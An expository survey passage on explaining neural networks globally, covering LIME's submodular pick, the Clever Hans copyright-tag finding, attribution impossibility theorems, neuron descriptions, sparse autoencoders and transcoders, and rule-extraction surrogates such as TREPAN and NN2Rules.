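Ribeiro and colleagues proposed that people should judge a model by reading a small, varied set of LIME explanations. Their method for choosing the set, the submodular pick, starts from a table $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of input feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. Each feature also gets an importance $I_j$, which is higher if the feature has large weights across many explanations. The coverage of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

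$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j.$$

The program repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage most, until the set has as many explanations as a person has time to read. Coverage is "submodular": the more the set already covers, the less a new explanation adds. This guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

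Reading a few explanations can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One explanation gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a coincidental link between message headers and atheism.

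On the example network, though, the submodular pick would fail, because it measures coverage only by which features appear in the explanations and not by how the network uses them. Almost every explanation involves both inputs, so the first choice already achieves full coverage. If it comes from the half where $x_1$ is larger, the reader sees slopes of 1 and −1 but not that they reverse elsewhere. A second choice adds no coverage, whichever half it comes from, so nothing in the method favours showing the other half.

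### The horse photographs

Clustering keeps the individual explanations and sorts them into groups of similar ones. Clustering the gradients of the example network recovers the two cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One still has to check which inputs are in each group, because a network that computes $-|x_1 - x_2|$ produces the same two groups in the same proportions, but with the inputs swapped between them.

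The best-known use of this idea is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

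To see what each classifier relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the model. Each neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

The scores that reach the pixels form a heatmap. The network's heatmaps for horse photographs highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small copyright tag from an online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

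Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output barely changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier label the car a horse.

People had found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis to search all the heatmaps of a class together. The method shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the most similar ones. It then builds a matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ records which heatmaps are linked and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of completely separate groups. In real data, some links usually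 connect different groups, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. A clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps split into four groups. One showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding scenery, and two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The photographs did not split this way, so sorting them alone would not have exposed the problem. The network's heatmaps did not split this way either.

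Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so this result confirmed that the method worked. The new finding came from the deep network's heatmaps for aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so preprocessing had padded the photographs with strips of pixels copied from their edges. Around aeroplanes these strips were mostly smooth blue sky, and one group of heatmaps highlighted them. People who had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while plain sky blue lowered it far less. The network still mainly recognised the aeroplanes themselves, with the strips as a secondary cue.

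People still had to decide which classes looked suspicious, work out what the heatmaps in a group had in common, guess the cause, and edit images to test the guess. They also noticed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on empty sky in the upper part of aeroplane pictures. They saw this in a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps, although the eigenvalues barely showed it. The method also compares heatmaps position by position. The tag was always near the bottom edge, and if its position had varied, the heatmaps highlighting it might not have formed a group.

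Averaging heatmaps also depends on where features appear in the images. The Fisher vector classifier's average horse heatmap was also bright in the corner containing the tag. But the deep network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or bow, and its average ship heatmap highlighted only the middle of the picture.

### Rules from image regions

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how much of it the network needs. Some researchers instead collect minimal sufficient regions, the image counterpart of sufficient subsets of input features. A region qualifies if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence in the class when everything outside the region is blurred or blanked out, and no smaller part of the region does the same. This condition is weaker than strict sufficiency. One image often has several such regions.

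Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, use these regions to compute statistics about whole networks. They divide an image into a coarse grid of patches, search for its minimal sufficient regions, and then delete patches from each region one at a time until confidence falls below half its original level. In transformers and in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, many of the reduced regions still gave fairly high confidence, which suggests that these networks add up evidence from many patches. Traditional convolutional networks needed fewer patches, and any of several different combinations was enough. Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that the main cause of this difference was the method of normalisation, the step that rescales activations inside the network. These statistics describe how a network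 combines patches across a dataset, but not what the patches contain.

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, describe image regions by naming the parts of the object they show. For their bird and car datasets, people labelled the parts in 15% of the images, and a program transferred the labels to the rest by matching each image with a similar labelled one. In a test on 158 categories, 84.28% of the transferred labels were correct on average. Each minimal sufficient region can then be written as a list of parts, such as "head, wing, beak". For each class, a greedy algorithm picks the list that covers the most images, then the one that covers the most of the remaining images, and so on. The result is a rule such as "the network recognises this bird from its head and wing, or from its head and beak".

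Rathore and Tadepalli derived the rules from 70% of the images in each class and measured coverage on the other 30%, counting each image only under the first rule that fitted it. They also tried rules about the positions of parts. In their hypothetical example, "head and body" covers 19% of images while "head above body" covers 54%, because the second rule can cover images from several different lists of parts. In their experiments, the positional rules covered more images than the plain lists for birds and cars, but not for ImageNet, a broader collection.

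Coverage is a lenient test because it counts how many images of a class fit a rule, but not how many images of other classes fit it too. The rule "head and wing" could cover every bee-eater and every albatross. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that one explanation may hold for several classes, so their rules cannot replace the classifier. Labelling errors also add up. If each label is right 84% of the time and the errors are independent, a list of three parts is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

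### Limits that more examples do not remove

Every method of combining attributions keeps their weaknesses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

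Their theorem concerns one input feature and a small range around its current value. For any behaviour of the model within that range, and any score whatever, a moderately flexible class of models contains a model with both. The reason is easiest to see with a single input feature, where completeness forces the score to be

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

We can raise or lower $f$ far from $x$ without changing it near $x$. This shifts the average, so we can give the score any value. Therefore, no method that uses only the score can beat random guessing on every model in the class when predicting whether the output rises or falls with the feature near $x$.

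This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

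The image result is narrow because each feature in it was a single pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to form a hypothesis about the effect of a whole region, then confirmed it by editing that region in the photographs.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in a different way in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider all the functions a model might be computing, given its output on one input, and ask whether an explanation makes this set less complex. They measure complexity by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. A gradient at one point does not reduce complexity at all if the model could be any differentiable function, and neither does a SHAP explanation if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

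Collecting more gradients does not obviously help, because a function that can bend arbitrarily sharply can do anything between the points. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if the function has low slopes and low curvature, and that SHAP explanations become informative if the trees are shallow. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. For the example network, a certificate that the slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere within 0.35 of (0.7, 0.2) would be far more informative than the same slopes at one point.

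### Questions that still have answers

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend fixing the question first and then choosing a method that answers it. For a small enough change to one feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive. For larger changes, one can simply run the model many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and we want to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. A test with $n$ random queries raises no false alarms and catches a real effect with probability at least

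$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the test is whether changing them by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. With $L = 1$, about 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the result holds only around one input.

Combining the attributions of many inputs can recover a whole function if the input features do not interact. Suppose $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then $f_i(x_i)$ minus its average, whatever values the other features take. Plotting this Shapley value against $x_i$ for many inputs traces the curve $f_i$, up to a constant.

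Averaging gradients can hide interactions between inputs. On the unit square, the functions $x_1 x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ have the same average gradient, (1/2, 1/2), and the same average absolute gradient. But in the product, the effect of raising $x_1$ depends entirely on $x_2$. Clustering does not reveal the difference either, because the gradient of the product is $(x_2, x_1)$, which spreads evenly over the square and forms no groups. Clustering worked for $|x_1 - x_2|$ because that function has only two linear pieces. Samek and colleagues point out that in deep ReLU networks, the number of places where the gradient jumps can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case.

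One response is to score groups of input features together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. In the example network, a score for the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ would credit the output to both inputs jointly but would not show that the network subtracts one from the other.

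## Explaining neurons and features one at a time

Researchers can also look inside the network and describe its units one by one. They usually start by running the network on a large dataset and collecting the inputs that activate a particular neuron most. A person or a language model then writes a short description of what these inputs share, such as "snow" or "text inside quotation marks". Researchers score the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activation on new inputs.

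Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, recount how Bills and colleagues automated this for language models in 2023. GPT-4 read the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on 5 to 10 new excerpts. One way to score the predictions is by their correlation with the real activations,

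$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \hat{s}(x)\, \hat{a}(x),$$

where $\hat{a}(x)$ is the real activation on input $x$ and $\hat{s}(x)$ is the predicted one, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the $N$ test inputs. A perfect description scores 1.

An ablation score measures whether the prediction errors matter to the network. Researchers replace the neuron's activation with the predicted one and record how much the network's loss $L$ (the error that training minimises) changes on each input. They compare this with the change from replacing the activation with its average:

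$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{average}}(x) - L(x)|}.$$

A score of 1 means the replacement makes no difference, and a score of 0 means the description is no more useful than always predicting the average.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Neuron $h_1$ of the example network has the activation $\max\{x_1 - x_2, 0\}$, so it is active on the half of the square where $x_1 > x_2$. On the 1% of inputs that activate it most, $x_1$ is always above 0.85 and $x_2$ is always below 0.15. Someone who saw only those inputs might reasonably describe the neuron as "active when $x_1$ is close to 1 and $x_2$ is close to 0". With cutoffs at 0.85 and 0.15, this description misses more than 95% of the region where $h_1$ is active, but as a yes-or-no prediction it still has a correlation of 0.44 with the real activation.

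The top 1% of inputs also account for little of $h_1$'s effect on the output. Ablating $h_1$ lowers the output by exactly its activation, and only about 5% of its total activation over the square comes from those inputs.

Oikarinen and Weng measured the same kind of share in ResNet-50, an image network. They set each neuron (in this network, a channel) to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ on an image is the average of these two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and calculated how much of the total absolute impact came from the top of the list:

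| Images, strongest activation first | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images are a tiny part of the dataset. MILAN, a popular tool for describing neurons, uses only the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, another such tool, uses the top 100. A gentler ablation than setting neurons to zero might change the exact percentages, but they would have to change enormously for 15 images to be enough.

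This would matter less if weaker activations came from similar images. Sometimes they do, as with one neuron in the last group of layers that is active for birds throughout its range, although the kind of bird varies. Neuron 136 in the same group is most active for snow and skiing, which is all the older tools describe, but at lower activations it responds mostly to dogs and similar animals.

The choice of cutoff can also affect comparisons between networks. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that a layer may look uninterpretable at high activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse. To address this, the paper divides each neuron's activation range into five bands and finds a logical formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that this produces about 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways.

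They instead describe a neuron by a weighted sum of at most ten concepts,

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where a separate model estimates the probability $P(c_i \mid x)$ that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$. They fit the weights to the whole range of activations. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, these descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The average ablation score rose from 0.02 to 0.07. That is a large relative improvement, but 0.07 is still close to the score for always predicting the average. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the neurons themselves, which may have no simple description.

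A good description of what activates a neuron also leaves out how the neuron affects the output. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) treats these as separate questions and notes that explanations of a neuron's effect on the output need their own evaluation methods.

### Why single neurons are appealing and misleading

Morcos and Leavitt (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that people turn to single neurons because they find it hard to think about systems with thousands of dimensions. A striking picture of one neuron then encourages them to assume, often without testing, that it shows how the neuron typically behaves, that the neuron handles its own distinct part of the task, and that the rest of the network works similarly.

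An image optimised to activate a neuron as much as possible can be unlike anything that normally activates it. Morcos and Leavitt borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron detects random noise. The "optimal" input for this neuron may be a plain grey square, but the images that activate it in practice look like television static.

Several experiments also count against the idea that each neuron has its own part of the task. Researchers had found a neuron in a text network that tracked whether the text's sentiment was positive or negative, but when others ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's activation differs between classes of input. The networks managed largely without selectivity, and some performed better. Neurons that respond to one class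 are the easiest to name, so this result is evidence against the view that the nameable neurons are the important ones. However, in one study of language networks, ablating neurons that were selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

### Choosing other directions

If neurons are poor units of explanation, one can describe directions across many neurons instead. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The comparison uses AlexNet's activations on ImageNet photographs and takes both neurons and components in order of variance.

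In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the first 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while it takes 2,782 individual neurons to account for the same share. Principal components are bound to capture more variance than the same number of neurons, because they are chosen to do so, but the size of the gap shows how widely the layer's activity is spread across neurons. Dey and colleagues also ablated components and neurons cumulatively. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

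In a test of interpretability, 22 people saw two sequences of image patches for each principal component or neuron. One sequence followed the direction from low to high values and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the one with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer.

However, a component can have high variance without affecting the output. In the example network, the first principal component of the hidden layer is proportional to $h_1 - h_2$ and holds 75% of the variance. The output is $h_1 + h_2$, which is proportional to the second component, so ablating the first would not change the output.

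Principal components also cannot undo superposition, because a layer never has more of them than it has neurons. In the earlier example, where the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ stores two features, the only principal component is $h$ itself.

### Learning a larger set of features

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for more features than there are neurons. It is a small auxiliary network that turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from the list:

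$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, for example $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the layer. The full set of features is called a dictionary. For $h = f_1 - f_2$, a sparse autoencoder could learn the two readouts from the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, as its features. They reconstruct $h$ exactly and are never active together.

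A transcoder imitates the computation a layer performs, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what the layer contains. Transformer language models alternate attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer of features of which only a few are active at a time.

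Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic, and on a small 18-layer model. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The training objective adds up the errors over all layers $\ell$,

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

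where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the prediction, and $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$. The $\tanh$ levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a time on average. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so a considerable part of what the MLPs compute is missing from it.

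People seem to find learned features easier to recognise than neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments on two image networks. They obtained features by non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of sparse autoencoders that splits activations into a few non-negative patterns. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or feature and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer from the images' categories alone, for example by noticing that one group contained no monkeys. The later experiments matched the categories of the two groups, which only partly removed this problem.

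| Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The two networks' neurons are about equally interpretable, but ResNet-50's learned features are more interpretable than the other network's. The test used only images that strongly activate a unit, so it doesn't show whether the learned features keep the same meaning at lower activations. In a small automated pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also found 100 random sparse-autoencoder features substantially more interpretable than 100 random neurons.

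### Features that split

Learned features have their own problem, called *feature splitting*, where many narrow features represent what a person would regard as one concept. Ameisen and colleagues found many features in Haiku that seemed to make the model produce a particular word. To see how general these were, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew.

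Twelve prompts are enough to rule out a general "during" feature in this dictionary, since such a feature would have to be active on all of them. They do not show that Haiku itself lacks a general representation of the word. The transcoder could have split a single representation in the model into several features, or each feature could represent a real difference between contexts that call for "during". Either way, the label "say 'during'" on any one of these features would be wrong for many of the relevant inputs.

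A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. A feature for New York can also carry the information that New York is an American city, so the dictionary needs one active feature instead of two.

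Smaller dictionaries have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. There may be no single right size, because a person might need a feature for American cities to answer one question and a feature for New York to answer another. Some researchers therefore train dictionaries with several levels of generality at once. The review *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current decomposition methods as a separate problem.

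### Checking labels against a complete domain

Researchers usually can't check a feature's label on every relevant input, but addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 problems $a + b$ with both numbers between 0 and 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other, so each plot describes its feature completely on these problems.

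The plots exposed numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. In one case, the researchers had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what came after the points in the texts where it was active. The feature was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The texts fit both labels, since 6 + 9 = 15, but the first label covers 1,000 of the 10,000 problems and the second at most 200. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature was specific to certain numbers or only looked specific because those numbers were common in the data.

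The two labels place the feature at different steps of the calculation. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose the two digits contribute $p(a)$ and $q(b)$ to this sum. Then

$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. A feature that receives the digits directly and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot mean "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs of digits, and the mislabelled feature was part of that step.

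Ameisen and colleagues expect features to be much harder to label when no grid lists all the cases, as with the features for dozens of gradations of refusal.

### The case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. An MLP computes the activations of a wide layer of neurons, and a matrix then mixes these into a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders treated the entries of this output vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the mixing step. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately there, which gives individual neurons a special status.

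They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, with sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". They scored neurons by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all the others to their average activation. When they used Integrated Gradients for attribution, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries, but somewhat larger than those made of sparse-autoencoder features. A different method, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, removed this difference in size. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference.

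Arora and colleagues' second test used questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Attribution picked out 257 neurons for this question. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

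These interventions show that some individual neurons have understandable effects. They are weaker evidence that neurons in general have understandable meanings, because the 23 neurons were selected from 257, and even their descriptions sometimes fit loosely. The main description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described by words ending in "un". The neurons in a small circuit also don't need to have only one meaning. The snow-and-dogs neuron could belong to one small circuit for skiing and another for dogs.

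Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on all their metrics, including automated interpretability scores. However, they set weakly active neurons to zero in this comparison, and Arora and colleagues object that they never tried the same tracing method with all the neurons in place of the transcoder. Neurons are also part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. On narrow tasks, the case for replacing neurons with learned features now looks weaker than it did in 2025. For describing what a unit does across all inputs, the human experiments still support using learned features, at least in image networks.

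### What a complete catalogue would lack

Even with a correct description of every unit, including its effect on the output when ablated alone, researchers could not predict what happens when several units change together. If a network outputs $\max\{u, v\}$ and its neurons $u$ and $v$ always have the same activation, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both sets the output to zero. Morcos and Leavitt describe a milder case in real networks, where ablating units one at a time suggested that selective units were no more important than others, but ablating many together suggested that selectivity was mildly useful. They attribute the difference to redundancy.

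Units can also supply different parts of one answer. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features represent a sum of roughly 92 and others a sum ending in 5. The answer, 95, depends on how later layers combine these features, so neither description contains it. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, Haiku answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit.

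A catalogue could list every pair of units, but the 30 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary form about 450 trillion pairs. Some effects also appear only when three or more units change at once.

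## Replacing the network with rules or a small model

Another approach describes how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, without describing its units. A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a rule list or a decision tree, that people fit to the network's outputs and read in place of the network. Surrogates are the oldest way to explain a network globally. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, review 89 papers on extracting rules and date the first method to 1988. Some methods only query the network, while others also use its weights or activations. Both kinds are judged by fidelity rather than accuracy, because the surrogate has to reproduce the network's outputs even where they are wrong.

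### Surrogates for the example network

The best linear surrogate for the example network is the constant 1/3, which explains none of the variance over the square. Two rules, on the other hand, are exact:

- If $x_1 > x_2$, output $x_1 - x_2$.
- Otherwise, output $x_2 - x_1$.

This list is short because its condition compares the two inputs with each other. Ordinary decision trees compare one input at a time with a fixed number, as in "$x_1$ is above 0.5", and often predict a constant in each leaf. If we cut the square into $k \times k$ equal cells and predict the average output in each, we leave a fraction $(3k-2)/k^3$ of the variance unexplained.

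| Rules (one per cell) | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 84% |
| 64 | 96% |
| 256 | 99% |

This is the usual trade-off between size and fidelity, and no finite number of these rules matches the network exactly. The conditions and formulas allowed in the rules determine how much larger the rule set must be for a given gain in fidelity.

When a program grows a tree one cut at a time, the best first cut also explains only about 3% of the variance, because neither input alone carries much information about the distance between them.

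### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a program called TREPAN that builds a decision tree for a classifier using only the classifier's answers. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training examples and label each one with the network's output. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf $n$ with the highest value of $\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$. Here, reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so it comes before one with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95%, which scores 0.02.
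3. Gather at least 1,000 inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to this leaf. If there are too few training examples, generate random inputs and ask the network to classify them.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the classes. Then try to improve it by building an "m-of-n" condition, which holds when at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. The program adds one condition at a time and either keeps $m$ the same or raises it by one.
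5. Split the leaf. Query the network further at each new leaf, and stop growing there if at least 95% of the inputs get the same class, with 95% confidence. Otherwise, put the leaf back in the queue. Continue until the queue is empty or the tree has 15 splits.

The extra queries are TREPAN's main advantage over a tree learned from data alone, which has fewer examples for each new split as it grows. However, TREPAN draws the value of each input feature separately, so its random inputs can combine values that never occur together in practice. The tree may then use some of its few splits to imitate the network on unrealistic inputs.

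Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons, trained on data about heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two kinds of DNA sequence. TREPAN's trees had 9 to 12 splits on average and agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of held-out examples. They also predicted the true labels better than trees learned directly from the data. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the networks and at most 74.6% for the other trees.

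### An exact list of rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, read the weights and produce a rule list with exactly the network's predictions. The inputs must be categories, so numerical features have to go into bins first. Their illustration is a small network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Its two hidden neurons simplify to

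$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3\,\text{red} + \text{medium} + \text{big} - 3), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{medium} + \text{big} - 1),$$

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The network answers "ripe" when $n_1 + n_2$ is above 1. For a red tomato, both neurons give 1 if it is medium or big and 0 if it is small. For a yellow tomato, both give 0. The network therefore answers "ripe" exactly when the tomato is red and not small.

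In larger networks, the program works through the layers in order until it reaches the output. For each neuron, it lists the combinations of categories that make the neuron active, together with the linear formula the neuron computes in those cases. It then merges these lists to find the rules for the next layer.

Lal and Mithal applied this to networks with only nine hidden neurons, in layers of six and three. They also made a shorter list of only the rules that fit at least one training example, and compared it with a simplified version of TREPAN that makes no extra queries.

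| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the shortened list | Fidelity of the shortened list | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

A list of 12,802 rules is too long for anyone to take in. Some of that length comes from the method, which considers the input features in a fixed order and so splits some rules into several narrower ones. But even the shortened lists contain hundreds of rules.

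Fidelity was also lower where the network made mistakes. On the cars that the network misclassified, the shortened list agreed with it 53.8% of the time and the tree 38.5% of the time, although both had about 95% fidelity overall. The network misclassified fewer than 4% of the test cars, so these figures come from only a few cars. Still, the tree's fidelity was lower on the network's errors than overall in all four datasets, and people often most want to explain errors.

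### Linear regions

The length of an exact list depends on the number of *linear regions*, which are the parts of the input space where a ReLU network computes a single linear formula. Once we fix which hidden neurons are active, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With $N$ hidden neurons there are $2^N$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, though many may never occur. The example network has four combinations, and only two cover any area of the square.

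To see how the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, take the function

$$t(x) = 1 - |2x - 1|,$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0. It folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. A layer of two ReLU neurons can compute it. If $k$ of these layers follow one another, the output goes up and down repeatedly and has $2^k$ linear pieces. With 20 layers, or 40 neurons, there are more than a million pieces.

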